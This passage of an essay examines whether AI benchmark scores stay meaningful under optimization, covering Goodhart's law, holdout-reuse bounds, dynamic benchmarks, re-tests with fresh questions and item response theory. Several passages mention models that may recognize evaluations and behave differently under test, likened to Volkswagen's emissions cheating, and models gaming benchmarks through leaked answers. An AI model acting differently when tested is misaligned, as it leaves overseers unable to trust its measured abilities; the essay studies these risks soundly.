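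The sharpest criticism concerns the frame. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most advanced models pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. When it launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues named GDPval as an example of the mistake and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led their table, though it was bad at software engineering. A software company that weighted the domains by its own needs might well have ranked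 the model lower.

"Mistake" seems too strong. GDPval's frame suits someone who wants to know how much of today's office work models can do, and GDPx's suits someone who wants to know where the best models will be worth their price. But GDPx's frame depends on a forecast about AI and may need to be redrawn whenever the forecast changes, while GDPval's uses wage and output figures that are available whatever AI does.

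A conventional frame gains authority if its scores predict something outside the test. In a December 2026 release that Newsroom America republished under a GDPval tag, OpenAI linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use of its models. This is the right kind of evidence, but only a start, because a higher-scoring model may also be cheaper or better advertised, which could also explain the growth.

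### Why failure proves little

The endless supply of possibilities does defeat sampling for one type of claim, that a model cannot do something, because a model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and the surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to check its work carefully, its win rate rose by 5 points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. GPT-5 could already inspect its pages as images, but it did so in only 15% of cases without the new prompt and in 97% with it.

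The gap can be much wider. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the neutral harness and 99.9% on OpenAI's own. Concluding from the lower score alone that the model could not solve the remaining puzzles would have been wrong, at least for the model combined with OpenAI's harness.

A success shows that at least one arrangement works, but to show that an ability is absent, a tester would have to rule out every arrangement, including prompts that nobody has written. Sampling estimates averages well but is poor at finding extremes. If a model fails on all 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts of that sort would succeed. That gives little reassurance about a dangerous ability, because a determined user needs only one prompt that works and won't be choosing at random.

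A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do with the tasks in question, provided that the successes are genuine and not the result of leaked answers. The bound is loosest when a test becomes too easy for models, as happened to METR's measure of task length, because a model that passes everything may be slightly or vastly better than the hardest question requires. Failures are more informative about narrower claims. If a hospital wants to know whether one system, with its prompts and tools fixed, summarizes discharge notes well enough, it has only one arrangement to test, so failures count against that system.

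## Mathematical results on scores that people optimize

Optimizing a model for a test may make its successes on that test less genuine. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco give the strongest version of this objection in their Issues in Science and Technology essay, calling measurement "inherently unstable". They accept that stricter protocols and better benchmarks could ease the problem, but do not accept that these could eliminate it.

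Their reason is that an AI test is not external to the thing it measures, because its results feed straight into the reward function, the signal that training pushes a model to increase. The model can therefore adapt without anyone understanding the test, whereas a teacher has to study an exam and change the lessons, and some teachers don't bother. People often ignore obvious ways to game a measure, but Gasser and colleagues don't expect a model in training to ignore them. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

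Gasser and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of it in 2015. Gasser and colleagues see the same risk in AI. Developers could build systems that behave differently under test, and models could come to do so without instruction, since there is evidence that advanced models can recognize an evaluation. Because they expect every benchmark to decay, they want each one to expire unless somebody revalidates it.

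The Volkswagen case doesn't quite support the word "inherently". The software cheated a test procedure it could detect, but the exhaust was still measurable, and researchers exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The essay describes a mechanism and gives examples, but it doesn't prove that every test must fail. How much damage optimization does, and whether it affects score levels, rankings or the construct being measured, depends on how the optimization works.

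### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, can break its connection with the goal. Here is an AI example of each.

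- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a company trains 50 versions of a model and releases the top scorer, part of its lead is good fortune on those particular questions.
- Extremal: the score tracks ability over the usual range and stops doing so at the extremes. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. Between 40% and 80%, a higher score is a sign of more ability, but beyond 97% a model can gain only by reproducing the mistakes.
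- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together because of some other factor, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. The example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a system that rewards length may get longer answers of the same quality.
- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal manipulates the proxy, as compiler writers did when they tuned their products to speed tests. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained small models on the public test scenarios of HELM, a collection of language benchmarks. The models earned strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalize.

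### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Write a model's score as M = G + X, where G is the score it deserves and X is luck, which averages zero. Suppose that 80% of the variance in scores between models is real, that the rest is luck, and that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. For a model that somebody selects because it scored 3 units above average,

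expected G = [Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))] × 3 = 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units above average.

The other 0.6 is luck. If the unit is one standard deviation of the scores, the true value lies between about 1.6 and 3.2 in 95% of such cases.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric diverges from the goal among the top scorers, but its effect is mild. A model that scored 2 units above average has an expected true value 1.6 units above average. Selection inflates the scores but doesn't change the expected ranking, and a tester who knows the 80% figure can correct a score by multiplying its distance from the average by 0.8. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, says this form seems the easiest to beat because you can "just use Bayes!" A critic in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suspects that it is ordinary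 error and not what Goodhart's law is about.

The ranking can be trusted only if the scores are equally reliable. On a short test where half the variance is luck, a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. On a long test where only 10% of the variance is luck, a score of 2.5 has a higher expected true value, 2.25.

The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed. But if errors follow a power law, so that rare ones can be enormous, and their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with less of what the tester wants.

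Suppose 1,000 models have true abilities averaging 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and ten of them have memorized enough answers to gain 30 points. Those ten score about 90%, while the best of the others scores about 76%. The ten therefore take all of the top ten places, although their average ability is no higher than that of the rest. Rare, huge errors are thus a bigger concern for testers than the typical error, and leaked answers are an obvious source of them.

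### One test, a thousand models

A test can become less reliable just because people keep using it, even if its questions never leak. Machine-learning researchers usually keep some data out of training to use as a test set, called a holdout. A model's score on the holdout estimates its true success rate, meaning its success rate over all questions from the same source.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers a single model. The chance that its score on n independent questions misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For k models that somebody fixed before looking at the test, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. With 10,000 questions, 1,000 models and a 5% risk:

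2 × 1,000 × exp(−2 × 10,000 × ε²) = 0.05

ε² = ln(40,000) / 20,000 ≈ 0.00053

ε ≈ 0.023

With 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores lie within 2.3 points of their true values. Testing a million models would raise that margin only to 3.0 points.

This calculation fails if developers choose each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored, as they normally do. The worst-case error is then of the order of the square root of k/n:

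√(1,000 / 10,000) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32, or 32 points.

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 32 points is a rough scale, not a forecast. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

1. The contestant submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point.
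2. The contestant keeps the 500 or so sheets that scored above 50%. These average about 50.4%.
3. For each question, the contestant takes the majority answer among those sheets.

The guesses mostly cancel out, while the tiny advantages add up. With these numbers, the final sheet scores about 57% on the test, and doubling the gain would take about four times as many submissions. The contestant still scores 50% on new questions.

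A score can be inflated without anyone cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 random attributes and labels set by coin toss. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and 10,000 held-out cases, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out cases. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's only mistake was using the held-out cases both to choose attributes and to measure accuracy.

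### Rationing the feedback

The attack and the innocent routine both exploit the information each score reveals, so one remedy is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. For each query, it compares the results on the training data and the holdout. If they agree to within a threshold, 4 points in the experiment, the analyst gets the training result and learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering queries.

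On the coin-toss data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They proved that the number of queries a holdout can support grows exponentially with its size, n, provided that the analyst overfits fewer than roughly n² times. Queries that don't overfit therefore use up little of the holdout.

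Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, suits competitions. It reports a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, it can report only about 20 improvements, however many submissions arrive. The worst-case error is on the order of the cube root of ln(kn)/n. The table compares this with the two earlier cases for a test of 10,000 questions. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful.

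| Models tested | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, every score reported | Adaptive, with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 32 points | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 100 points | 12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | no useful limit | 13 points |

Blum and Hardt simulated the random-guessing attack with 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard. The error grew rapidly with the number of submissions under the scoring rule of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, but stayed small under the Ladder. They also rescored a real Kaggle contest on photo quality using its 1,785 valid submissions. The two methods gave nearly identical rankings, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the comparison shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use, while the evidence that it helps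 under attack comes from the simulation.

These algorithms are limited counterexamples to the claim that measurement under optimization is inherently unstable. Developers can use test results to guide development for as many rounds as they like, and the error stays bounded. But the guarantees have gaps that matter for AI.

The first is computational. Other researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can use n questions to give accurate scores for more than roughly n² models if an adversary chooses the models adaptively. With 10,000 questions, that is 100 million models. The Ladder avoids this barrier because it tries to score only the best model so far.

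Contestants can also open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If one contestant opens ten accounts, the organizer needs ten times as many questions to keep the same accuracy.

AI benchmarks often report several scores for each model, such as one per subject. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers an organizer who reports the best result so far under any weighting of the criteria that a user requests. The test size needed for valid reuse has an abrupt transition, and in one range the extra test data needed for adaptive use grows exponentially with the number of criteria. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, richer feedback consistently produced larger gaps between leaderboard and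 true scores, and more false winners.

The most important gap in these theorems is that they define the "true" score as the success rate on all questions from the same source. A developer who trains on thousands of look-alike problems can therefore earn a score that is accurate for that source but misleading about mathematical ability. The theorems can protect the level and the ranking, but they do not address whether the score measures the intended construct. They also assume that the questions stay hidden, so they do not cover leaks into the training data, and that a model treats a test question like any other question from the source. Volkswagen's software broke the equivalent assumption by behaving differently during emissions tests.

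### Why real models overfit less than the worst case

Researchers have used some benchmarks far more than the square-root formula seems to allow. It is unclear why benchmarks should give reliable rankings under such heavy use, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of the work of the group Hardt now leads in Germany.

Part of the answer is that real models resemble one another. The random answer sheets in the attack were independent, so each added a new chance of a high score by luck. A model that answers almost exactly as its predecessor did adds almost none. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 models built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and measured how often each pair was both right or both wrong on the same picture. The pairs matched on 85% of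 pictures, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the pictures, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

They then calculated how many models a researcher could test on ImageNet's 50,000 pictures while keeping every score within 1 point of the truth, with 95% confidence. The standard calculation gives 257,397. Accounting for the similarity gives about four times as many, and a stronger assumption about the pattern of mistakes gives about 100 million.

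These counts apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also proved that enough similarity between models tightens the adaptive bound, and they found similarity above 97% among models that an automatic search had chosen step by step. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and they leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

Developers' habits probably help as well. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* limits this explanation, because people who track many criteria at once get more information than the Ladder would release.

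A more general approach is to measure how much a model's design depends on what its developers learned from the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure this by the length of the message needed to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test. If 100 bits suffice, there are at most 2^100 such models, and putting that number into the first calculation gives a margin of about 6 points, however many attempts the developers made. A recipe of well-known methods and a few settings has a short description, but a model that has memorized the answer key needs a long one, so no useful bound applies to it.

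The mathematics shows how misleading scores can become and which conditions prevent it, but someone has to find out how alike a laboratory's models are, how many variants the developers tried and how much they learned from each score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that researchers commonly adjust a model's training settings directly on the test set, yet no earlier study had isolated the effect on a widely used benchmark. The most direct check is to write new questions and measure how far scores drop.

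### Benchmarks that chase the models' mistakes

Some researchers prefer to keep changing the test. In a dynamic benchmark, people add questions that the current model gets wrong, and developers then train a new model on the enlarged collection. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed the limits of this process in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

They assume that in each round developers can reduce a model's error on the current mixture of questions to some small rate ε, say 5%, but not to zero. Annotators then find exactly the questions in the whole domain that the model gets wrong. The organizer mixes these failures with the original questions and all earlier failures for the next round. At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer.

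If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough, because no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. No two of the three could then be wrong on the same question, so the majority would always be right. With imperfect training, three rounds still improve on a fixed benchmark. They reduce the error to the order of ε², which is 0.25% for an ε of 5%, as long as the original questions resemble the whole domain. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that further rounds need not help, because for any number of rounds there are cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, or about 0.03%.

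The cause is forgetting. After 20 rounds the mixture has 21 equal parts, the original questions and 20 sets of failures, so each part is less than 5% of the whole. A model with a 5% error allowance can then get every question in one of those sets wrong and still meet its target. Running three such sequences one after another and combining the results reduces the error to the order of ε³, but takes nine rounds of collecting questions.

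Wrong answer keys worsen the problem. No model can reliably match a randomly assigned answer, so annotators looking for questions that models fail keep finding questions with such answers. If the share of these questions in the domain exceeds ε, they eventually make up a substantial part of the benchmark, which then no longer represents the domain.

These are worst cases, and Shirali and colleagues note that the proof does not rule out a lucky sequence of models whose error keeps falling. So they simulated the process 100 times on a set of small photographs and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. They first removed every item that a reference model got wrong, so that a perfect score was possible. The error levelled off above zero on both sets. On the photographs, runs kept their early advantage or disadvantage however long they went on.

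The theorem concerns whether a dynamic benchmark leads developers to better models (the compass use), not whether its scores are accurate. The design also makes measurement harder, because each round consists of questions that the previous models got wrong. The difficulty therefore changes from round to round, and the scores lack level stability unless the organizer finds a way to link the rounds.

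## Experiments that test the same models again with new questions

Researchers can keep difficulty closer to constant by following a benchmark's original instructions to write new questions. They then run existing models on the new version and compare the scores with those from the original. Models finished before the new questions were written cannot have been trained on them or tuned to them.

If all the models lose about the same amount on the new questions, the ranking stays intact, but if some lose 8 points and others lose nothing, part of the old ranking probably came from familiarity with the old test.

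### ImageNet rebuilt

ImageNet's test asks a model to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test after almost a decade of competition on the same pictures. They collected pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site that ImageNet's makers had used, and showed each one to at least ten crowd workers with the original instructions. From these pictures they assembled 10,000 new test images.

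Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 points, but the order barely changed. These are five of the models that Recht and colleagues tested:

| Model | Original score | New score | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

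Across all the models, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old score, minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 60% would get about 46%, so the first model's lead would grow from 20 points to about 22.

The later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than the earlier ones did, which is the best evidence about the cause of the drop. Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images a score is accurate to within about 1 point. If the cause were researchers tuning their models to the old test pictures, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. The result counts against the view that optimizing for a benchmark must always make it a worse measure, though ImageNet's competitors all used the same fixed set of training pictures, and language model developers don't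 work that way.

The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from the same pool of Flickr photos. All the labels were correct, but the versions differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed its category. On the version that most closely matched the original's level of agreement, scores averaged 11.8 points below the old ones. With pictures that at least 70% of workers had chosen, the drop was 3.2 points, and with the pictures chosen by the most workers, scores rose by 2.1 points. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) that followed AlexNet, so the rule for choosing among correctly labeled pictures changed scores about as much as several years of research did.

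The rule hardly affected the ranking, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model to explain why. They assume, as IRT does, that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the network's skill minus the picture's difficulty. Harder pictures then lower every score without changing the networks' order. The model also predicts that, on a suitably stretched scale, the old and new scores would lie on a straight line, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. The real scores did so from 21% to 83%, as expected if skill at this task had an interval scale, but Recht and colleagues caution that their model is only an illustration.

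### Different pictures, same order

A faithful rebuild tests only small differences in the data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to differ as much as possible from ImageNet while keeping its size of 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, whereas ImageNot has unrelated categories such as "cleats" and "batter". Software matched web pictures to categories by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two collections apart was right 97% of the time.

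They then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to more recent ones, from scratch on the new pictures. They knew which order to expect, so they fixed the number of tuning runs per design in advance to keep themselves from adjusting a network until its rank matched. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Scores ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both.

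So researchers who had competed on ImageNot instead of ImageNet would probably have picked the same winners. The evidence is weaker for designs that never became famous. Salaudeen and Hardt chose their nine designs partly by popularity, and these were popular because they had done well on ImageNet. The sample would therefore miss any good design that researchers discarded because ImageNet misjudged it. Several designs ranked next to each other also had scores so close that noise could have swapped them, and Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which the order did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets.

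### Rankings as the product

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the ImageNot study, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because rankings replicate surprisingly well while accuracy figures don't replicate even between similar datasets. He calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning, because researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them away.

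Hardt doesn't think this record carries over to language models. One reason he gives in his essay is that nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on. Another is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to that ranking can change the order at the top. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt, who has written a new book on the subject, considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but not beyond repair.

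An invented case shows how that can happen when the organizer ranks models by their average place. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. The organizer then adds two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, which raises its average to 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

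### Fresh questions for language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test set for GSM8K, called GSM1k, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They had people write new school mathematics problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of 2,108 drafts after checking the answers and matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder for them.

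Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower in almost every size and release, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Sampling error on 1,205 problems is about 2 points either way for a model near 80%, so it can't explain the largest drops, but it could explain a drop of 1 or 2 points. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that leaked questions are part of the cause.

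Uneven drops can change a ranking, but the overfitted models could still do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, roughly matching much larger models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models avoided a drop because they had learned to reason well enough that leaked questions no longer helped. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

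### Training on the test task

New questions can't reveal every unfair advantage. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines models trained on the type of task a test uses, but not necessarily on its questions. Developers do this openly, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the training text, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating.

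They compared 56 base models, which have had their main training but no later tuning as assistants. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. They then gave all 56 models the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

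Two further experiments support their explanation. Giving only the older models this extra training produced gains of about 9 and 22 points, similar to the newer models' earlier lead. The researchers also tested all the models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The newer models had no lead in the usual format, where the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. They had a large lead when the researchers listed the four options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from greater skill at multiple-choice exams.

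This is worse for Hardt's ranking thesis than the GSM1k result. Fresh multiple-choice questions would have favoured the newer models just as the old questions did, so a re-test would have confirmed a ranking that depended on practice. Whether the ranking was wrong depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Someone who wants to use a model as it comes may not care why it handles the format well, but someone asking which company has the better training method should. In his essay, Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who prepared for the exam and a stronger one who didn't.

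Giving each model the same extra training corrects for this, but the tester needs access to the model's weights or a company willing to do the training. The test also measures the model after the extra training, which may differ from the product people use.

### Re-tests in 2026

Developers now routinely check their training data for leaked test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, to find copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can find a leaked question but cannot show how much general practice the model got on that type of task during training.

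Testers can guarantee that questions are new without keeping them secret by using events from after a model's release. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, to judge pairs of research papers and then tested them on such pairs. The original models came out on 30 July and 6 August 2025. The smaller version was right on 80.9% of 638 pairs from January to July and 80.4% of 194 pairs from September to December. The larger version went from 83.4% to 81.4%. These results are encouraging, but with only 194 later pairs, the comparison could easily have missed a real drop of 5 points.

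*HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, follows a similar design with newer models. Its latest sample has 454 rows of data released from 1 July 2026 onwards, just after Claude Fable 5.1's June training cutoff. Data released after the cutoff is new to the model, but it may not be as hard to predict as earlier data, because difficulty varies from month to month.

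A tester can also alter an old question slightly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant but tempting detail. The detail hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated easy. This fits poorly with the idea that each question has a single difficulty number, although part of the effect may be that models got more of those problems right without the detail and so had more correct answers to lose.

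### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models repeatedly on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four, each made of one original question and close variants of it. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of 18 models, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

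Some of that fall occurs simply because the strict score requires every attempt to succeed. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The strict score is still more useful for someone who wants to automate a task. It also separates models that the ordinary score leaves almost tied, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% among the five best. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

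SimpleBench, an earlier test of questions that people find easy, shows why a new scoring rule was worth trying. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7%, and the statement on its website that this beat every model has since been crossed out.

Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore contains more traps than everyday use does, and it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general. The selection also favours models outside that group, because a question could qualify by exposing a weakness that only one of the five had.

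The type of failure does seem to carry over to other tests. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of 21 visual abilities, none of the models in one comparison scored above 27.5% on counting. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the abilities, Qwen 3.8 Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two, so their overall ranking could depend on how the abilities are weighted.

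### What a new set of questions can settle

If people find the new questions as hard as the old ones, re-testing can show how much a score was inflated. Testing many models can also show whether their scores were inflated equally. A single model's lower score could mean either that the original questions leaked or that the new test is harder, which is why Recht and colleagues needed dozens of models to tell the two apart.

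Testing the same models on new questions does much less to show that a benchmark measures the right thing, because a faithful copy repeats the original's flaws. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching captions, without having people pick the pictures, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. They conclude that ImageNet's pictures are stereotypical examples of their categories. Rebuilding it by the original method could easily reproduce that bias. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and new questions don't help if a model recognizes those as a test too.

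Even the ImageNet result doesn't show whether years of tuning had lowered every model's true score by the same amount, since an equal loss would not change the models' order. Recht and colleagues point out that settling this would take a second test set, drawn at random from the same collection as the first and kept hidden for several years. They knew of none for ImageNet. A benchmark's makers could provide one with little effort by splitting their questions at random when they finish and publishing only half.

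## Psychometric studies: models as test-takers without a population

New questions can show that old scores were inflated, but they leave the tester with scores on two different scales. School examiners face the same problem every year because they can't reuse last year's exam. They solve it with statistical methods that start from a defined population of pupils.

### How human tests get a scale

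Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists build a personality questionnaire. They first choose a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Then they write questions, give them to a sample of that population, and estimate how strongly each answer reflects the trait. They drop weak questions and repeat the process until the statistics look sound. The finished questionnaire is suited only to that population, just as the SAT, an American university entrance exam for older adolescents, is the wrong test for young children.

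Testers of ability usually do this with IRT. Its two-parameter version, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies to AI systems, gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a is 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, if ability is one unit above difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 27% if ability is one unit below.

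Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so testers have to choose both. In human testing, they base these choices on the population. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, sets the mean ability to zero, so a pupil's ability is measured relative to the average pupil's.

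Once testers know how difficult each question is, they can compare pupils who sat different papers. If two pupils each score 50%, one on a paper where every question has difficulty 1 and the other on a paper where every question has difficulty −1, their abilities are about 1 and −1 respectively.

### When a question is harder for one family

This comparison assumes each question has the same difficulty for everybody. The general form of this condition is measurement invariance, which requires test-takers with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. When a question breaks this condition, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call the violation differential item functioning in their review *Large language model psychometrics*.

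Suppose that two families of models both have ability 1, but a mathematics question has difficulty 0 for the first family and 1 for the second, perhaps because the second developer's training data rarely used the question's notation. The first family then succeeds 73% of the time and the second 50%. Anyone who assumed the question was equally difficult for both would underestimate the second family's ability.

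To check whether a question is harder for one model family than for another, a tester can estimate each model's ability from the other questions, then compare how models of equal ability from the two families do on that question. If they differ, the tester can drop the question or give it a separate difficulty for each family. But if every question is one unit harder for one family, its models give exactly the same answers as models that are one unit less able. The answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the tester needs outside evidence, such as how the models do at real work.

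*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for questions whose difficulty differs between the language versions of a benchmark. For each language, it uses the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors to align the difficulty scale with the English one. A question whose difficulty still differs after alignment shows differential item functioning. This method can show whether two versions differ on a few questions or on most of them, but it can't detect a handicap that the anchors share with all the other questions.

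### Nobody can draw a random sample of models

Sühr and colleagues ask what a representative sample of language models would be, and they have no answer. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified copies of a few originals, and some were specialized for tasks such as writing code. Researchers haven't agreed whether a model should count as one individual or as a whole population, since the same model can give different answers each time. The collection of models also changes every month, so a norm based on this year's models would soon describe systems that few people use.

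Voudouris and colleagues conclude that IRT estimates built only from performance data can't be measurements of capability. Adding stronger systems to the analysis or removing weaker ones shifts every estimate, but a system's capability can't depend on which other systems are included.

Part of this shift is harmless. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, with the average set to zero. If a tester adds a model with ability 4, the average rises to 1, and resetting it to zero changes the four abilities to −2, −1, 0 and 3. The gaps between the original three stay the same, and the tester can avoid this relabelling by fixing zero at one old model's ability instead of the average.

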